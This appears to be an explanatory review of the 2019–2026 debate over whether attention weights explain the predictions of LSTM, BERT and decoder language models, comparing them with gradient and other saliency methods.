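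The amount of information the model mixed between words before applying attention made a large difference. When each word could take information only from its two neighbours on either side, the label changed after fewer removals than with a recurrent network. With no mixing, it changed sooner still, and attention generally predicted importance as well as gradients did, or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's result with their context-free classifier. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

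### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find Jain and Wallace's correlation experiment convincing but reject the conclusion drawn from substituted weights. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the layer that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. No trained model produced the new weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter don't accept them as an equally good explanation of what the original model did. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce them.

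The search also had so much freedom that it would be surprising if it found no alternative weights. A classifier with two labels reduces the whole text to one number, and new weights have to sum to 1 and produce the same number. An IMDB review has 179 tokens on average, so these are two equations with 179 unknowns. That leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can change, provided they stay positive.

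Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation isn't wrong just because another one exists. In their words, attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". They propose four tests of whether attention can serve as an explanation, and run them on LSTM classifiers for the two-label tasks.

### Uniform weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether each classifier needed attention by training it again with the same weight on every word and comparing the F1 scores.

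| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned attention weights barely help on SST, AG News and 20 Newsgroups. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case. Their objection weakens some of the evidence against attention, since attention's correlations with gradients and leave-one-out were lowest on 20 Newsgroups. It doesn't explain the low correlations in general, because correlations on AG News were typical of the other tasks even though attention is just as unnecessary there.

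Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested how much attention varies by chance, by training eight more copies of each classifier from different random starting points. On SST, the copies' weights were close to the original's. For patients without diabetes, they differed widely, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients less remarkable. But if retraining moves the attention to other words, an attention map describes one copy of the model and not the evidence that the task requires.

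### Weights in a simpler model, and a model trained to attend differently

The remaining two tests are connected. For one of them, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a second LSTM classifier that copies the original's predictions while giving its attention to other words. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

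where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities, and KL measures how far apart their attention weights are. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on different attention. Unlike the search by Jain and Wallace, this produces a single model whose own attention layer has to work for every text. The table gives F1, with the average divergence from the original weights in brackets.

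| Task | Original | Best adversary with divergence above 0.4 | Adversary with λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 (0.409) | 0.690 (0.646) |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 (0.481) | 0.938 (0.576) |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 (0.514) | 0.815 (0.623) |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 (0.405) | 0.905 (0.615) |

Adversaries therefore exist even under these stricter conditions. On IMDB, one reaches a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, without any loss of F1. F1 falls substantially only on the diabetes dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but say the earlier search made it look considerably easier than it is.

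They then tested whether the adversary's weights were as useful as the original ones. They built a simpler classifier that processes each word without context, and gave it a fixed set of attention weights for both training and testing.

| Weights imposed on the simpler classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
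| Taken from the original LSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary with λ = 0.001 | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights help more than those the simpler classifier learned on its own, although the gain is at most 0.017 on tasks other than diabetes. The adversary's weights do much worse on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights from ordinary training contain real information about which words matter, and that an adversary can't easily reproduce it.

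This is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, but it isn't evidence that the original classifier relied on the words they highlight, because the test measures how useful the weights are to a different model. An adversary's LSTM may have moved information from "wonderful" to "a" before the attention layer gave "a" a high weight. Its weights would then work with its own vectors but be useless to a classifier that reads each word in isolation.

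The adversary is also a different model from the original. Its success shows that accurate predictions don't determine where a model attends, but the original's weights could still accurately reflect what the original did.

### Must an explanation be unique, and must it be faithful?

The argument from substituted weights works only if an explanation must be unique, or nearly so. Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "lifeless", and either word is enough for a negative prediction. Highlighting only one would be incomplete but not false. Jain and Wallace recognise this possibility and would want the model to highlight every sufficient clue, though they grant that others may be satisfied with one.

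This defence of attention works only if each highlighted word is a clue. It doesn't cover the shift in attention from "waste" to "was", since "was" is no reason to think a film is bad. If the output stayed the same because the LSTM had carried information from "waste" to the position of "was", the two sets of weights may draw on the same evidence at different positions. A reader who assumes that the weight on a position shows reliance on the word there would then be misled.

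The other disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that if it only has to give people a believable account, it doesn't matter that other accounts exist, and the right test is to ask people. None of the three 2019 papers ran such a test. If an explanation has to be faithful, they accept that the uniqueness requirement makes sense, and they say their own adversaries are a reason for caution for anyone looking for one true account of a prediction. The two papers therefore agree more about faithfulness in LSTM classifiers than their titles suggest.

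They compromise by calling attention a partial view into the model. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts this view for a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case, but still checks the explanations by removing the sentences with the highest attention scores and observing the predictions. This check is sensible because it would be informative whichever side is right about the word "explanation".

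### Why not use a saliency method?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue that people usually consult an attention map to learn which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed to give that answer. They include gradients, word removal, and relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the layers and divides it among their inputs. These methods typically follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in it, where each vector may already mix information from several words.

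Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from saliency. Suppose a model outputs $2x_1 + 5x_2$, with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0$. The gradients are 2 and 5, so the output is more sensitive to $x_2$. Saliency can be measured by multiplying each gradient by its input, which gives 6 and 0 and correctly attributes the whole output to $x_1$. Jain and Wallace compared attention with a gradient score that is equivalent to the absolute value of gradient times input, because they differentiated with respect to the entry that marks which word is present.

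Convenience is a weak argument for using attention as an explanation, since gradients take one line of code and one backward pass to compute. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients when one could use the gradients themselves. They cite Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who trained models to give little attention to certain words even though the models demonstrably relied on them. A developer checking whether such a model relies on words it should not use would be falsely reassured by its attention map.

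They still consider it reasonable to study what attention heads do, and they accept that attention maps may suit other users. In one experiment they cite, people completed a task faster with help from attention trained on human labels. They also admit that saliency methods have faults. Removing words creates unfamiliar text, some methods give unreliable results, and a list with one number per word can't show how words combine. Anyone who replaces attention with gradients therefore still has to test the gradients.

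### From one attention layer to BERT

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues surveyed the dispute in 2022 and argued, according to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024), that the usefulness of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. Consistent with this view, Bastings and Filippova report that, in experiments, random attention weights hardly reduce performance in text classification, while uniform weights reduce it substantially in translation. The survey's evidence in favour of attention as an explanation includes the match that Clark and colleagues found between BERT's heads and grammar, but this match is evidence of plausibility, not of faithfulness.

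Attention matters more in BERT than in the LSTM classifiers because it is the only way information moves between positions. In an LSTM, words influence each other before the attention layer, so the model can use context even with uniform weights. In BERT, if every other position gave "record" a weight of exactly zero in every layer, "record" could not affect the prediction at [MASK]. The objection that a model may not need attention therefore doesn't apply to BERT as a whole, though it may apply to single heads, such as those that Kovaleva and colleagues made uniform without hurting performance. Even so, a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean greater reliance, because a word's contribution also depends on its value vector.

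Substitute weights should also be harder to find for BERT. In a two-label classifier they only have to keep one number unchanged, but a BERT head outputs 64 numbers, and in short texts almost any change to the weights changes them. Later layers could still cancel the difference, but when BERT predicts a hidden word, the new weights would have to preserve the probabilities of 30,000 tokens. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that among the tasks in *Attention is not Explanation*, the results were hardest to manipulate by shuffling the weights on the CNN questions, which have the most open-ended answers. None of the 2019 papers searched for substitute weights in BERT.

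The problem of mixed vectors also applies to BERT, where nothing similar reduces it, because BERT mixes words in every layer. Correlations with gradients would not settle whether attention shows which words BERT relies on, either. *Order in the Court* (2021) includes attention in a comparison of explanation methods. Lopardo and colleagues report that it concluded, for an LSTM and DistilBERT, that agreement between methods is not a valid test unless the right answer is known.

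Lopardo and colleagues also describe three studies in which transformers worked well with uninformative attention. In the first, a transformer learned to process correctly nested brackets, and its accuracy stayed high even though the attention in a layer could be nearly random. In the second, models that learned the topics of texts came close to the best possible performance with uniform attention, because other parts of the model compensated. The third found two ways for a transformer to count tokens, one of which used attention weights that hardly depended on what the tokens were. These tasks are much simpler than BERT's, but the results show that a transformer does not have to store its solution in its attention weights.

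### What the weights omit even in a single layer

To compare attention with other explanations mathematically, Lopardo and colleagues analysed a classifier with one layer of several heads and no recurrent network. Each head's output comes from the query at [CLS], as in many BERT classifiers. One can write the model's output as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_t \alpha_t^{(i)}\, s_t^{(i)}$$

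where $K$ is the number of heads, $\alpha_t^{(i)}$ is the attention weight on token $t$ in head $i$, and $s_t^{(i)}$ is the score that the final layer gives to that token's value vector. The text counts as positive if the total is above 0. An attention map shows the weights and leaves out the scores. The following example has two heads and invented numbers.

| Token | Head A: weight, score | Head B: weight, score | Average weight | Contribution to output |
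|---|---|---|---|---|
| popular | 0.6, 2 | 0.5, −2 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| questionable | 0.2, −3 | 0.4, −4 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| film | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The output is −0.95, a negative judgement that comes entirely from "questionable". The contributions of "popular" in the two heads nearly cancel, but average attention still ranks it first and does not show that "questionable" counts against the text.

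A real example from Lopardo and colleagues follows the same pattern. All the methods they compared on a sentiment model gave "questionable" a high score, but the average and the maximum of the attention weights both ranked "popular" first, which no other method did. Only LIME and the product of gradient and input showed that "questionable" made the prediction more negative. Lopardo and colleagues also derived exact formulas for the gradient and LIME explanations of their classifier, and concluded that these methods can capture more than attention weights do.

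In this classifier, each value vector depends only on its own token and position, so mixing across layers can't explain why the attention weights don't show the sign and size of a token's effect. The classifier is much simpler than BERT, but the weights in every BERT head omit the same information, and BERT also mixes information between tokens across layers.

### Redirecting attention in decoder models

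Recent tests on decoders let researchers compare attention with what a model then writes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests a language model that is told not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model went on to use the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. The paper treats attention weights as a sign of where information can travel, not of whether the model uses it. These figures are averages over heads, so the weights in a single head could still differ between the two outcomes.

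In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights directly in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA models. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they call function tokens, help a model retain context by relaying it. If so, more attention to these tokens might improve predictions. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers.

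At the largest setting, the average weight on function tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT (a relative increase of 16%) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA model (a relative increase of 24%). GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA did not improve significantly. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10–30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at 40–90 tokens. The larger LLaMA got worse by up to 5 points, but Dangal and Shakya ran it with only two random seeds and call the result preliminary.

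The measured increase is smaller than expected. Adding 2 to an attention score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so if function tokens together held 30% of a head's attention, each one's weight should rise about 2.5-fold. Heads that already gave nearly all their attention to function tokens would show a smaller rise, which may explain part of the difference. But OPT's starting value of 0.0113 is also its average for all tokens at the same distance, so the check may not have isolated function tokens. Dangal and Shakya ran the check only at a distance of five tokens, and acknowledge that the change could have been weaker at the longer distances where they found no benefit.

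They also found that inserting commas at clause boundaries damaged predictions less than inserting random words. They infer from this that function tokens matter because of the computation in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive. But the random words went into random places, so the position of the commas may account for some of the difference. Another possible explanation is that these decoders shorten the vectors of common words, as Kobayashi and colleagues found BERT does. Extra weight on "of" or a comma would then add very little.

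Another of Dangal and Shakya's experiments supports their conclusion less than they claim. They hid a fact among similar ones and tested whether each model could pick out the right name. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5%, where guessing would give about 25%. LLaMA's attention also falls faster with distance, by 90% between 5 and 80 tokens compared with 82% for OPT. The model that retains more attention therefore also retrieves more, although Dangal and Shakya describe the result as the opposite of what attention would lead one to expect. The results within each model are better evidence for their view. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, both models retrieved the name more often even though their average attention over that distance fell. However, the spacing between the facts changed at the same time.
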